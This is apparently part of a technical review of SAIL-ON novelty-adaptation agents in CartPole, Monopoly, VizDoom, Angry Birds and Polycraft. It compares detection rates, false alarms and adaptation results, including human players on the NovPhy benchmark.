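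The action results also reverse the order the difficulty grades suggest. WSU's evaluators meant smaller changes to be harder to detect, but the agent took 15 episodes to detect the easy ones and four to detect the hard ones. The grades match the damage much better, since the agent's balancing time fell from 63% at the easy grade to 32% at the hard grade, and the balls that did the most harm also produced the clearest evidence of a change.

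The agent also wrote a line of text describing what had changed, and WSU's evaluators scored it by hand. In every trial with an agent or action change, the agent correctly named the type of object and the property affected, such as the balls' velocity. It didn't try to say how the property had changed.

### Why it missed relations and interactions

Boult and colleagues classify the relation and interaction changes as nuisance novelties, which count as different by the evaluators' measure but don't affect how well the agent does its task. The WOW-agent balanced the pole for 85% to 90% of the time after these changes, and neither its performance nor the baseline's visibly fell when the changes began, so failing to detect them did little harm in this test.

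But harmlessness doesn't fully explain the misses, because easy agent changes also did little damage and the agent detected all of them within about four episodes. Detection depended on whether the change showed up in the 64 measurements. The designers had expected relation changes to involve things like a tilted floor or altered friction, which would make the cart and pole move unexpectedly. They now suspect that the actual effects were smaller than the errors the agent already made in the normal world.

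The agent's designers had misunderstood the interactions category. They expected changes in how balls affected the cart, so they relied on counts of collisions and failures. After the test, they concluded that WSU's changes probably concerned how balls affected one another. The agent discarded patterns between the balls by combining their data into shared minimums and maximums. For example, two balls could begin to move in step without changing those figures.

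The test for whether a change harmed the agent was lenient. The designers called an agent robust in a trial if its performance stayed within two standard deviations of normal. By this test, the WOW-agent was robust in 88% of trials with hard agent changes, although it balanced the pole only 64% of the time, compared with about 90% when changes had no visible effect. Performance in this task normally varies so much that an agent can get much worse before any single trial looks abnormal.

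### What a stricter threshold costs

The alarm threshold sets how large an error must be before the agent treats it as a sign of novelty. In the illustration above, the limit is 1.52 at a 90% threshold, 2.15 at 99%, and 2.63 at 99.9%. A change that causes errors of about 2.3 would trigger an alarm at 99% but not at 99.9%. Lowering the limit to 1.52 would catch smaller changes but also cause many more false alarms.

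Boult and colleagues did not publish results for a range of thresholds, but they did compare the WOW-agent with a version that used bell curves instead of Weibull curves. In its first form, this Gaussian version counted every deviation from the mean, however small, and raised a false alarm in every trial. The designers then made it ignore any measurement within three standard deviations of the mean. False alarms fell to between 17% and 33% of trials:

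| Type | Difficulty | False alarms | Detected | Missed | Delay (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Easy | 30% | 70% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Agents | Medium | 33% | 67% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Agents | Hard | 20% | 80% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Actions | Easy | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Actions | Medium | 17% | 83% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Actions | Hard | 20% | 80% | 0% | 6.3 |

The delays again include the correction for trials without a correct detection. Without it, the Gaussian version seems to detect agent changes about one episode sooner than the WOW-agent, but the corrected delays are almost identical.

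For these changes, the stricter rule reduced false alarms without causing any misses. But at the same setting, the Gaussian version correctly detected none of the relation or interaction changes, which are subtler. The WOW-agent, which raised no false alarms, detected four in 180 trials. A more sensitive setting might have caught more of them, but it could also have raised more false alarms. The first Gaussian version raised one in every trial, so it couldn't correctly detect any change.

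The WOW-agent was also slower to detect some changes. It took 15.3 episodes to detect easy action changes, while the Gaussian version took 6.7 but raised false alarms in a third of those trials. The WOW-agent was faster on hard action changes.

The distribution of each measurement mattered as well as the strictness of the threshold. Some measurements fell beyond three standard deviations much more often than a bell curve predicts, which caused false alarms. Others had firm limits, such as a ball's position between the walls, so a value could be abnormal while still close to the mean. Raising a single threshold for all measurements would have reduced the false alarms but missed more of these abnormal values. The Weibull fits instead gave each measurement its own threshold.

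### How Coltrane searches for the smallest change

The WOW-agent can report that the balls are moving strangely, but it doesn't work out new rules for their movement. Coltrane, an agent from Charles River Analytics, tries to repair its model of the world and then plan with it. HYDRA, a planning agent that also played 3D CartPole, takes a similar approach, according to Holder and colleagues.

*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of Coltrane, which organises its knowledge in layers. For dice, the lowest layer contains individual rolls, the next contains the probability of each face, and the one above contains the kinds of dice that could have those probabilities. Each layer predicts what should appear in the layer below.

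If an ordinary die comes up 8, Coltrane can reject its model at once. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because Coltrane has to count the results and use a statistical test to decide when they are too unlikely for a fair die. It can't compare the fair die with a better explanation because it doesn't have one yet.

Coltrane looks for that explanation by making small edits to its model. Suppose a player lands on Boardwalk and its price has doubled. The change may affect only Boardwalk, both blue properties, or every property on the board, and rents may have doubled too. Coltrane combines each plausible group of properties with each plausible group of charges and keeps the combinations that fit what it has seen. If Park Place then turns out to cost the usual amount, Coltrane drops every explanation in which its price also doubled.

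When several explanations fit, Coltrane ranks smaller changes first, on the assumption that a novelty usually alters only part of a familiar world. This suits SAIL-ON well, because evaluators often created a novelty by replacing a single function in a simulator. The search can still become very large. Coltrane's designers found that when a player landed on an unexpected square, the system sometimes had to track thousands of possible board layouts. *Coltrane*, the 2025 paper on the later system, describes applying the same kind of search to a program that calculates how each action changes the world and is written in an ordinary programming language.

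### How Coltrane changes its plans

Like the 2023 Arizona State and Tufts agent, Coltrane chooses its moves by simulating them under its current understanding of the rules. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on moves that have done well so far.

Coltrane also uses rules of thumb to guide the search, such as keeping some cash in reserve and pursuing the sets with the highest rents relative to their prices. It calculates these from the same model, so if the red properties become cheap and their rents go up, it starts to favour them without being reprogrammed. After simulating 100 actions, or roughly 10 to 20 turns, it stops and judges the position from a table of expected income and costs, which it recalculates when it learns of a change. According to Holder and colleagues, the later version also finds new rules of thumb and adjusts the weight of each rule.

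### Coltrane's Monopoly results

Coltrane's designers, Loyall and colleagues, first tested it on 11 Monopoly novelties of their own choosing. Coltrane usually identified changed prices, colours and positions within two to four games. It took 25 games to identify loaded dice and 100 to identify a switch to a single die, although the designers say elsewhere that a change in the number of dice is quick to detect. Coltrane never detected a higher charge on the cards that make players pay for repairs, a change it would see only when somebody drew one of those cards.

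To measure adaptation, the designers played 100 games per novelty with detection on and 100 with it off. Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games (50%) with detection and 484 (44%) without, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from two novelties. One cut the price of the red properties to a quarter and multiplied their rents by ten, and the other stretched Boardwalk over ten squares. In the other nine, detection added only 18 wins in 900 games, which could easily be luck.

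USC then ran a hidden-novelty test of about 120 trials, each with 20 games. Coltrane reported novelty in 66% of the games that contained it. When it detected a change, it took an average of 0.32 games, so it usually noticed during the first changed game. The average rises to 6.79 games when the designers include trials in which it noticed nothing. Like Georgia Tech's agent, Coltrane mostly detected a change straight away or not at all. This may be partly because the trials were short, since Coltrane needed 25 games to detect loaded dice in the designers' own test.

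Coltrane won 50.0% of games before the novelties and 51.8% after them, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points on the second figure. It kept its strength, but the test doesn't show that it improved. It was a weaker player than the 2021 Arizona State and Tufts agent, which won 76.5% of its normal games in a USC evaluation. Coltrane's designers stopped it from surveying the board, so it could discover a new property only when someone landed on it. Its detection rate is therefore a better measure of learning from play, but the restriction may have lost it some games. Some trials contained no novelty, to check for false alarms, but the designers don't report how many occurred.

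A small Polycraft test in the same paper shows that an agent can detect a novelty and still fail to adapt to it. Coltrane detected all eight of the designers' own novelties but scored zero on two of them. In one, a fence surrounded the trees it needed. In the other, the arena's outer walls were made of a different material. The new walls didn't affect the task, but Coltrane apparently ran out of time considering what the new blocks might do.

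### The few public VizDoom scores

*Coltrane* covers a formal external evaluation and demonstrations by the designers. Its abstract reports that the agent's performance returned to earlier levels or better. An overview by Holder and colleagues, who include Coltrane's lead developer, confirms that the designers demonstrated the agent in Monopoly and VizDoom. Neither the abstract nor the overview gives detection rates, false alarms or win rates for VizDoom, or specifies who ran the VizDoom tests.

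The public VizDoom figures that do exist come from Bercasio and colleagues, who work at PacMar Technologies and Parallax Advanced Research. They tested a reinforcement-learning agent after training it on 100 normal games. The agent had no reported means of detecting novelty, so the results show how much damage the changes did, not how well an agent can notice or adapt to them. It won 991 of 1,000 normal games, then played 1,000 games with each novelty:

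| Novelty | Games won |
|---|---|
| The player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| The player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| The game rotates the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Each sideways or other shift in position costs 1 health point | 31.5% |
| Each rotation costs 2 health points | 0.4% |
| Each rotation swings the player a further 15 degrees left | 0.0% |

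The researchers were looking for changes that strongly affected a baseline agent, and their method let them revise or replace any that didn't, so these drops don't show how fragile the agent would be against novelties in general.

The last novelty is the most interesting one for adaptation because the baseline agent lost all 1,000 games with it, even though the change doesn't make aiming impossible. A left rotation now turns the player 60 degrees instead of 45, and a right rotation turns it 30. Combining the two would let an agent face 12 evenly spaced directions, compared with eight in the normal game. An agent that compared its predicted heading with its actual one could discover the new angles after one rotation in each direction. The baseline agent continued to use what it had learned about 45-degree rotations.

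## Adapting to changed physics in Angry Birds, and how people compare

An agent in CartPole can push the cart 200 times in an episode and correct one push with the next. In Angry Birds, it gets only a few shots per level, and after launching a bird it can at most trigger the bird's special power. It therefore has few chances to test a changed world, although a single shot can move a whole pile of blocks.

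### What the agent sees

The ANU team built its environment by modifying Science Birds, an open-source clone of the game. In *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues explain that an agent can request a screenshot or a list of the objects on the screen at any time. The list gives each object's outline, colours and identity number, so an agent that requests it repeatedly during a shot can follow every object's path without image recognition. The team provided the list because it wanted to test physical reasoning rather than computer vision.

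The list leaves out mass, friction, bounciness and health, which is the damage an object can take before it breaks. The agent also has no simulator for trying out shots beforehand, whereas the WOW-agent had its own copy of CartPole's physics.

Xue and colleagues published 12 sample novelties. A few are visible before the first shot, such as a new bird that looks like a dark pig. Others change only the display, by removing the colours or rotating the picture 180 degrees. Rotation leaves the physics unchanged, but an agent that aims from the picture will shoot the wrong way. Many of the rest are invisible until something moves or breaks. For example, one triples the health of wooden blocks, and another raises the red bird's bounciness from 0.3 to 0.9.

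### Working backwards from a shot

Since the agent can't look up a hidden property, it has to infer the property from its effects, and different changes can have the same effect. Suppose a bird lands further away than expected. On level ground and without air resistance, the distance it travels is:

range = v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

Here v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the strength of gravity. The bird flies 21% further if the launch speed rises by 10% or if gravity falls by about 17%. It follows exactly the same curve in both cases, so the agent couldn't work out which change had occurred even from a perfect picture of the bird's path.

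Flight time would distinguish the faster launch from the weaker gravity. It equals 2v × sin(θ) ÷ g, which is 10% longer with the faster launch and 21% longer with the weaker gravity. An agent that records the bird's position over time can therefore tell the two apart. It doesn't need to do so to hit an exposed pig, because the same correction to its aim works in both cases. The difference matters when the plan depends on falling blocks, since weaker gravity slows them too.

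Mass, like friction, can be observed only in certain events. Heavy and light blocks fall at the same rate, so an agent can't judge a falling block's mass until it hits something. Health is even harder to judge, because a block that survives a hit may have more health than before or may have taken a weaker hit. In their 2021 test with 20 people, Pinto and colleagues gave stone blocks five times their normal health. Some players suspected the change early but fired more shots to make sure, while others didn't notice it.

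### The 2021 AIBirds novelty track

AIBirds, an annual competition for Angry Birds agents, added a novelty track in 2021. It was a hidden-novelty test by an evaluation team, since the ANU organisers kept all six novelties from the entrants:

- **Class:** an egg-shaped object that costs the player 10,000 points when hit, and a bird that slides along the ground
- **Attribute:** red pigs, and a stronger launch for the red bird
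- **Representation:** an upside-down game, and swapped colour channels

Each agent played ten trials per novelty, and each trial had up to ten normal levels followed by 40 changed ones. It also played ten trials without novelty, for a total of around 3,500 games. The scores below are in millions of points and count only changed levels that the agent solved. The delay includes the level on which the agent reported the change, so the best possible delay is 1.

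| Agent | Detected | Delay (levels) | Class score | Attribute score | Representation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 19.5 |

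CIMARRON, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, scored the most points. OpenMIND won the detection prize, which rewarded speed as well as accuracy, but came fifth on points. BamBirds, which had won the standard competition in 2019, scored highest on class novelties although it correctly detected almost nothing. On attribute changes, CIMARRON scored two and a half times as much as BamBirds. An agent that looks for green pigs may not find red ones, and it will overshoot if it assumes the old launch force.

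The delays of exactly one level for BamBirds and Shiro are suspicious. Both agents' results are consistent with reporting novelty on the first level of every trial. Because a trial could start with no normal levels, an agent that did this would occasionally be right, always with a delay of one level.

Xue and colleagues don't report scores on normal levels, so we can't tell how much of CIMARRON's lead came from adapting and how much from being a better player. The organisers don't appear to have published comparable results for later years.

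### How NovPhy forces a player to adapt

ANU's NovPhy benchmark deals with this problem better, and its designers also tested people. Gamage and colleagues released it in 2023, and a journal version with Pinto as first author followed in 2024. The benchmark combines eight novelties, one for each of the program's types, with five physical scenarios. Destroying the target takes one force in the single-force scenario and several in the multiple-forces scenario. In the other three, the player must make something roll, fall or slide into the target.

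For each of the 40 combinations, the team designed a normal level and a changed level by hand, then generated 350 variations of each. It made sure that the player couldn't avoid the novelty and needed a different solution in the changed level, so an agent can't do well just because its usual strategy happens to avoid the change. For instance, when a new fan blows from left to right, the player has to use the wind to roll an object further than it would normally go.

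The drawback is that novelty becomes easy to detect, at least in principle. The agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. Gamage and colleagues accept this because they care more about adaptation than about detection.

### The agents and the people

The team compared 11 agents. Datalab, Eagle's Wing and Pig Shooter came from earlier AIBirds competitions and followed hand-written strategies. Pig Shooter's only strategy was to shoot at a randomly chosen pig. A random agent chose its shots without using any information about the level.

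The other seven agents could learn. Six of them were versions of two neural networks, DQN and Relational, trained by reinforcement learning. Each network had an offline version that kept its trained strategy throughout, an online version that continued its ordinary training after the change, and an "Adapt" version that used NAPPING, a component for adapting quickly. The seventh agent, Naive Adapt, tried combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one solved a level, then reused that combination until it failed.

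NAPPING's developers also worked on the NovPhy benchmark, so the results for the two agents that use NAPPING come from people testing their own method. This is less of a problem for the competition agents, which other people built years before the benchmark existed.

The human players were 47 unpaid volunteers aged 20 to 35. None were experienced players, and some had never played Angry Birds. Each volunteer played ten trials in about half an hour. A trial had one to four normal levels followed by four changed ones, and after every level the volunteer said whether anything was new. Roughly 12 people played each combination. The agents played 40 trials of each combination, with 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 changed ones.

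### Detection by people and agents

People correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed level. Datalab and Eagle's Wing each detected it in about 45%, the random agent in 28% and Pig Shooter in 15%. The learning agents have no detection scores because the evaluators told them when the novelty began.

These figures are weak evidence of what an agent could notice in principle, because the team gave the four agents simple detectors that tracked only how often the agent passed recent levels. For three of the agents, the detector raised an alarm when the pass rate over ten levels was at least 1.5 standard deviations from its usual value. A person would notice a pink pig immediately. The agents could also request the colours, but their detectors didn't use them and reacted to the pink pig only if it affected the pass rate.

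People also had an advantage because their trials were shorter, with fewer normal levels on which they could raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% per level and trial lengths were spread evenly, a person would avoid false alarms in 95% of trials and an agent in 68%.

People had the most trouble with changes they couldn't see. They detected a stronger updraft in the single-force scenario least often. The normal game already has a patch of rising air, called Air Turbulence, and the change only made it push harder. Players who missed the change did about as well as those who noticed it, because it required only a slight correction to their aim. When the air pushed down instead of up in the rolling scenario, the solution changed much more, and players who missed the change did significantly worse. With about a dozen people per combination, though, these comparisons are based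 on very few players who missed a change.

### Adaptation by people and agents

The table gives the share of levels passed late in a trial. For people this means the last two of the four changed levels, and for agents the last 20 of 40. Each figure is an average over the five scenarios.

| Novelty | What changes | People | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
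| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 79% | 80% | 66% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 73% | 67% | 21% |
| Actions | The updraft gets stronger | 78% | 56% | 63% | 13% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% | 72% | 33% |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity is inverted | 92% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
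| Goals | The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78% | 45% | 54% | 29% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 21% | 20% | 29% |

On average, people passed 84% of these levels and the two Adapt agents passed 44%. NAPPING clearly helped with most novelties. With the fan, for example, DQN Adapt passed 73% of levels, while the version that only continued its training passed 21%.

The gap between people and agents was widest with the moved slingshot and the inverted gravity, which together account for about three fifths of the overall gap. The agents failed here because of the trajectory planner ANU supplied, which takes a target and calculates how to pull back the bird to hit it. The planner assumes normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, so an agent that relied on it could choose new targets but couldn't correct its aim. The random agent, which picked its own release points,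 passed 3% of levels with inverted gravity, more than any agent that was trying to win.

Gamage and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the planner and suggest that future agents rely on it less. Without these two novelties, people passed 80% of levels and the Adapt agents just under 60%. People still have a clear advantage, but it is half as large as when the two novelties are included.

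The storm is a better example of a failure to adapt. In the rolling version, the player has to use up the first bird to start the storm, then let the wind roll an object to the pig. An agent that judges each shot by its immediate result has no reason to use a bird this way. The versions of DQN and Relational that never changed their strategy passed slightly more of these levels than the Adapt versions, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

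The gap between people and the best agent was largest in the multiple forces scenario, where people passed 87% of levels and the best agent passed 17%. The gap was 42 points for single force and between 22 and 30 points for rolling, falling and sliding.

The Adapt agents beat people on one novelty, the magnetic objects. But the agents had already seen at least 20 changed levels before the ones counted in their late score, while people had seen only two. The published averages imply that people passed about 47% of the first two magnetic levels and 69% of the last two, so they were still improving quickly when the trial ended. Over the same number of levels, the agents did worse than people even on this novelty.

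### Was it a fair comparison?

People and agents played under quite different conditions, and the differences don't all favour the same side.

| Condition | People | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A few normal levels per trial | Training on normal levels of the same design |
| Told when the change came | No | Yes |
| Changed levels per trial | 4 | 40 |
| Memory of earlier trials | Kept | Erased |
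| Aiming | Could adjust to any direction | Through the fixed planner, for the agents that adapted best |

The agents had more practice at the specific task than the people did, ten times as many attempts, and a warning that the game had changed. In these respects, the human lead is more impressive than it looks from the raw scores.

Memory helped people. Each volunteer played ten trials, but there were only eight novelties, so at least two trials repeated a novelty the volunteer had already met in another scenario. Volunteers also soon learned that something would change within a few levels, and the question after each level reminded them to look for it.

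People also brought knowledge from outside the game, since most adults know what fans and magnets do. A fan may violate an agent's model of Angry Birds but be familiar to the person playing, so NovPhy partly measures how quickly people recognise something they already understand. A fairer test of learning would include forces unlike any in everyday life. The magnets come closest, since they repel their own kind and attract everything else, and people had their lowest pass rate with them.

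The comparison shows that these volunteers needed far fewer attempts than these agents to cope with the same changes. It doesn't show whether a better way of learning, a better starting point, or both explain the gap, and for two of the eight novelties it mostly measures the planner's limits.

### Newer agents

NovPhy's agents predate the use of large general-purpose models to play games. Such models might start with some of the everyday knowledge of physics that the volunteers had, but tests of these models so far differ from NovPhy in important ways.

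*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that can read images on 34 levels of the commercial Angry Birds game. The models saw a screenshot and chose the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 14 levels, while a human player solved 22 and random play solved six. None of the levels had hidden changes, so the test measured ordinary play. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. *ICPRL* (2026) uses the same set of games to test a model trained to learn from its own failed attempts. It lets the model retry the same level, whereas NovPhy allows one attempt at each.

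More recent models can learn a lot about an unfamiliar physical system if they can experiment. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested this on two-dimensional physics puzzles in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*. On the two hardest kinds, models that had to answer without experimenting solved almost none. When the models could run simulations, alter the scene and write down lessons for later attempts, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 100% on one kind and 76% on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose to 83% and 96%.

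One model wrote down the lesson that changing an object's drop height by 0.25 units moved its landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. An agent would need the same kind of knowledge to correct its aim after a change in gravity. But the physics in these puzzles didn't change partway through, and the models could test an idea before committing to it, whereas a NovPhy agent has to learn from shots that count.

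Nobody appears to have published a test of newer agents on NovPhy since the 2024 article, so it is unclear whether the human advantage it found has narrowed or disappeared. A useful retest would let agents aim without the planner and compare them with people on the same four changed levels.

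## Revising plans in Polycraft

An Angry Birds level takes a few shots, but the main Polycraft task takes a plan of roughly 60 actions, according to *NovelCraft* (2022), which presents a dataset collected in Polycraft. Later actions depend on earlier ones, so a change to a single step can ruin the rest of the plan. The agents that the company SIFT and Tufts University built for this task plan ahead and predict what each action will do, which helps them notice when a step goes wrong. Changes that they don't encounter while carrying out their plans are harder for them to notice.

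### Making a pogo stick

The evaluation team at the University of Texas at Dallas (UT Dallas) asked agents to make a wooden pogo stick. Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023), in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*, describe the basic arena as a field of 30 by 30 blocks with five trees, a crafting table and walls of unbreakable bedrock. The agent has to:

1. chop down trees for logs
2. craft planks, sticks and a tree tap
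3. place the tap on a tree
4. collect rubber from the tap
5. craft the pogo stick from sticks, planks and rubber.

One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. Wood is limited, and wasting it can make the goal impossible, as Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), who designed the Tufts agent, point out in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*. For example, an agent that chops down every tree before tapping one can't get any rubber.

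The agent sends one command at a time, and more complex commands cost more. Teleporting ten blocks, for instance, costs ten times as much as walking one. A game ends when the agent makes the pogo stick, gives up, runs out of time or exceeds a total cost of one million.

The agent can ask for a screenshot or for a text description of the arena, its inventory and the available recipes. The description includes the name of each block, so the agent can detect a new kind of object by checking its name against a list of known names. This is much easier than recognising a strange object in a picture.

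In a later version of the task, Goss and colleagues added more rooms, characters who trade, and rivals the agent has to avoid. They also built a second task, in which the agent carries an object through a four-room maze. Their reinforcement-learning agent for the maze succeeded about 94% of the time on normal layouts it hadn't trained on. The team has published 547 scenarios for the two tasks, each in three versions of 100 games. Designers can now train on these scenarios, so a good score would no longer be evidence that an agent can handle hidden novelties.

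A novelty can block the agent's plan (a fence around the crafting table), shorten it (a tree that yields extra wood) or have no effect on it (a new wall material). Some novelties affect several steps at once. *NovelCraft* gives the example of trees that produce no rubber. The agent should chop those trees for wood and save its tap for one of the others.

### How a plan can reveal a change

UT Dallas's baseline agent for the pogo stick task is a planner. It needs no training, because people have written down the rules of the task for it in a standard planning language. The rules list what each action requires and what it does. A simplified entry might look like this:

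**Break a tree**
Requires: the agent is facing a tree
Effect: the tree is gone, and the agent has one more log

The planner looks for a sequence of actions in which each one makes the next possible and the last produces a pogo stick. A second file describes the arena, so the planner still works if the trees or the crafting table are somewhere else. But people write the rules by hand, so if breaking a tree suddenly requires an axe, the plan will still have the agent break it without one.

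As in Monopoly, an agent can use such rules to notice when an action unexpectedly fails or has a different effect, such as producing two logs instead of one. It can also detect a change when its planner can't find a way to reach the goal, or when it sees an object that isn't in its rules.

An unfamiliar object is usually the earliest sign of novelty, since the agent can see a fence, for example, before it needs to get past it. But an agent that only looks for new objects will miss a new property of a familiar one. A failed action can reveal that property, but only when the agent tries the action, and a helpful change may never cause a failure. To notice a helpful change such as extra logs, the agent has to compare the result with what it expected.

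HYDRA, the planning agent that played CartPole and Angry Birds, also attempted the pogo stick task. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) explains that HYDRA searches for changes to its model that would make the agent competent again.

### How OpenMIND tests its guesses

OpenMIND is an agent from SIFT, which also built the semi-random Angry Birds detector that showed false alarms could raise a detection score. The agent uses Metric-FF, an existing planner that can handle quantities such as costs and numbers of logs. Musliner and colleagues' contribution is a set of general rules for changing the agent's plans and goals when something unexpected happens. They don't claim that the planner or the overall design is new.

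The process starts with an unexpected observation, such as a failed plan or an unknown item. OpenMIND then generates several possible explanations and connects each to predictions it can test. Suppose it finds an axe for the first time. One explanation is that axes are useful tools for some action. If so, breaking a tree might have a lower action cost with the axe than without it. OpenMIND can compare the two costs and keep using the axe if the prediction was right.

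It can also test whether an action works at all, whether it has a particular effect, or whether it makes a plan possible where none existed before. Depending on what it observed, OpenMIND can change its behaviour in these ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Prefer a tool | Break blocks with the axe because it lowers the cost |
| Add an earlier goal | Make an axe before starting on the pogo stick |
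| Avoid an object | Stop trying to break a block that never breaks |
| Reinterpret the input | Treat a recipe as if someone had rotated it |
| Remove the new object | Break the fence, then return to the original plan |
| Do anything | In Angry Birds, shoot at any object if no pigs are left but the game isn't over |

Removing the new object and "do anything" are last resorts. To remove a fence, OpenMIND doesn't need to know what it is or why it appeared. It only has to guess that the original plan might work again without the fence. "Do anything" is for changes that OpenMIND can't perceive, when it has no object to remove and no obvious goal to pursue. OpenMIND also keeps retrying changes that didn't help the first time, which makes sense for an obstacle like a fence, where breaking one block may not clear a path.

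Musliner and colleagues call reasoning about explanations their "big science idea", but they also found that agents could often do without it, using very general strategies that needed no model of what had changed. They suggest that some random behaviour would also get an agent past certain obstacles it had never detected. Holder and colleagues similarly report that, across the whole program, characterising a novelty did not significantly improve an agent's ability to adapt to it.

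OpenMIND could not yet learn that an action had a new, helpful effect, such as a broken block yielding more than one log. Musliner and colleagues left this for future work. They also planned to have the agent gather evidence over several tests and track how often each action succeeds.

The simulation developers evaluated OpenMIND on hidden novelties, and its results at months 12 and 18 of the program were reported as "generally improving". This is encouraging, but we can't tell from this how often the agent detected a change in Polycraft or completed the task afterwards.

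### When an axe isn't worth making

Musliner and colleagues use the axe to show why noticing an opportunity isn't enough. Breaking trees takes less effort with an axe, so an agent that already has one should use it. But making an axe from scratch takes more effort than it can save in a single game, so an agent that has only the recipe should ignore the recipe.

In general, making a tool is worthwhile only if:

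number of uses × saving per use > cost of making it

Suppose, for illustration, that an axe costs 6,000 to make and saves 1,000 per tree. An agent that needs three trees would save only 3,000, which is less than the cost of the axe. It would have to chop down more than six trees for a net saving, and the basic arena has only five. The arena also resets after each game, so the agent can't reuse the axe in later games.

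But the agent doesn't know the saving in advance. To find out, it might have to make an axe once and lose 3,000 in that game. Once it learns that the axe isn't worth making, it should return to its original plan for the rest of the trial, where it would behave exactly like an agent that had never noticed the recipe.

UT Dallas's difficulty grades don't always reflect how hard it is for an agent to score well. Muhammad and colleagues explain that in the easy version of an axe novelty, the agent starts with the axe. In the medium version the axe is lying on the ground, and in the hard version the agent gets only a recipe. The hard version is the most difficult to exploit, but if making and using the axe takes more effort than it saves, an agent can get the best possible score without changing its plan.

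### How the Tufts agent handles a fence

The agent that Muhammad and colleagues described in 2021 also uses Metric-FF, but it relies more on logical inference than on a set of possible plan changes. It stores facts about the arena and the expected effects of each action. After every action, it updates those facts, requests a new description of the arena and compares the two. Like the Monopoly agents, it treats a wrong prediction as a likely sign of novelty.

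The designers demonstrated this in their own copy of the task. As soon as the agent had all its ingredients, a fence appeared around the crafting table. The agent expected empty air there and had never seen a fence, so it reported a novelty and added the fence to its knowledge. Its rules listed bedrock as unbreakable but didn't cover fences. By default, the agent assumed it could break anything not listed as unbreakable, so it planned a route through the fence and finished the pogo stick.

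In the designers' test, the agent took an average of 90.4 steps with the unexpected fence and 87.7 without it. When the designers told the agent beforehand to expect a fence, it took an average of 94.8. They think the extra rules made planning more complex, so the planner found less efficient routes.

The agent could be wrong about the fence, so it needs a safe way to test new beliefs. It keeps its knowledge in three layers. The first holds facts that apply to every task, the second holds what it has learned over repeated attempts at one task, and the third holds beliefs that last for a single attempt. The agent can test a belief in the third layer and move it to the second only if it proves correct.

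### The hidden-novelty test

UT Dallas then ran a hidden-novelty test with 180 scenarios, which covered only class and attribute novelties. The evaluators knew nothing about how the agent worked.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Detected | False alarms | Tasks completed (mean) | Tasks completed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Easy | 98.4% | None | 91% | 97% |
| Class | Medium | 100% | None | 86% | 97% |
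| Class | Hard | 89.8% | None | 77% | 97% |
| Attribute | Easy | 68.1% | None | 85% | 97% |
| Attribute | Medium | 64.0% | None | 76% | 97% |
| Attribute | Hard | 65.3% | None | 76% | 96% |

Muhammad and colleagues measure detection as recall, the share of changed games in which the agent reported the novelty. The standard deviations are the largest possible for these averages, which happens only if every trial scores either 0% or 100%. In each trial, then, the agent reported the novelty in every changed game or in none, so recall here is also the share of trials in which the agent noticed the change.

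The medians show that the agent completed nearly every task in a typical trial. The means are lower because it failed badly in some trials, and in four of the six groups its worst trial had a completion rate of 0%. The average for hard class novelties was 77% because the agent handled most of them almost perfectly but a few stopped it completely.

The paper also reports an overall completion rate of 56%, with a median of 82%. These figures can't come from the same results as the table, where all six means are at least 76% and all six medians are at least 96%. The overall figures may cover additional trials or use a different calculation. Quoting only the 56% would make the agent look much worse than the detailed results do.

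### What the agent missed

The designers had expected their agent to detect every novelty because it tracked objects and actions so closely. When they looked into the novelties it missed, they found that it didn't track everything the evaluators had changed. One type of novelty, for example, changed the material of the boundary walls. The agent had no expectations about that material, so the change didn't contradict anything it expected.

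Missing this change did little harm, because the walls play no part in making a pogo stick. In the easy attribute trials, the agent detected 68.1% of novelties but completed 85% of tasks. If each trial counts equally, it must have completed at least 53% of the tasks where it missed the change, even if it completed all the others.

Noticing the walls could even be a disadvantage, as it apparently was for Coltrane in its designers' own Polycraft test. The Tufts agent avoided that problem by not looking at them. A better agent would notice the walls, run one or two quick tests, and continue with the task.

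Other novelties were a problem because the agent didn't explore. In one case, a new tool lay off the agent's route, and the original plan gave the agent no reason to make a detour, so it never picked the tool up. The agent could still finish the task if the tool only saved some effort, but if the task had become impossible without the tool, the agent would fail every game until it happened to walk that way.

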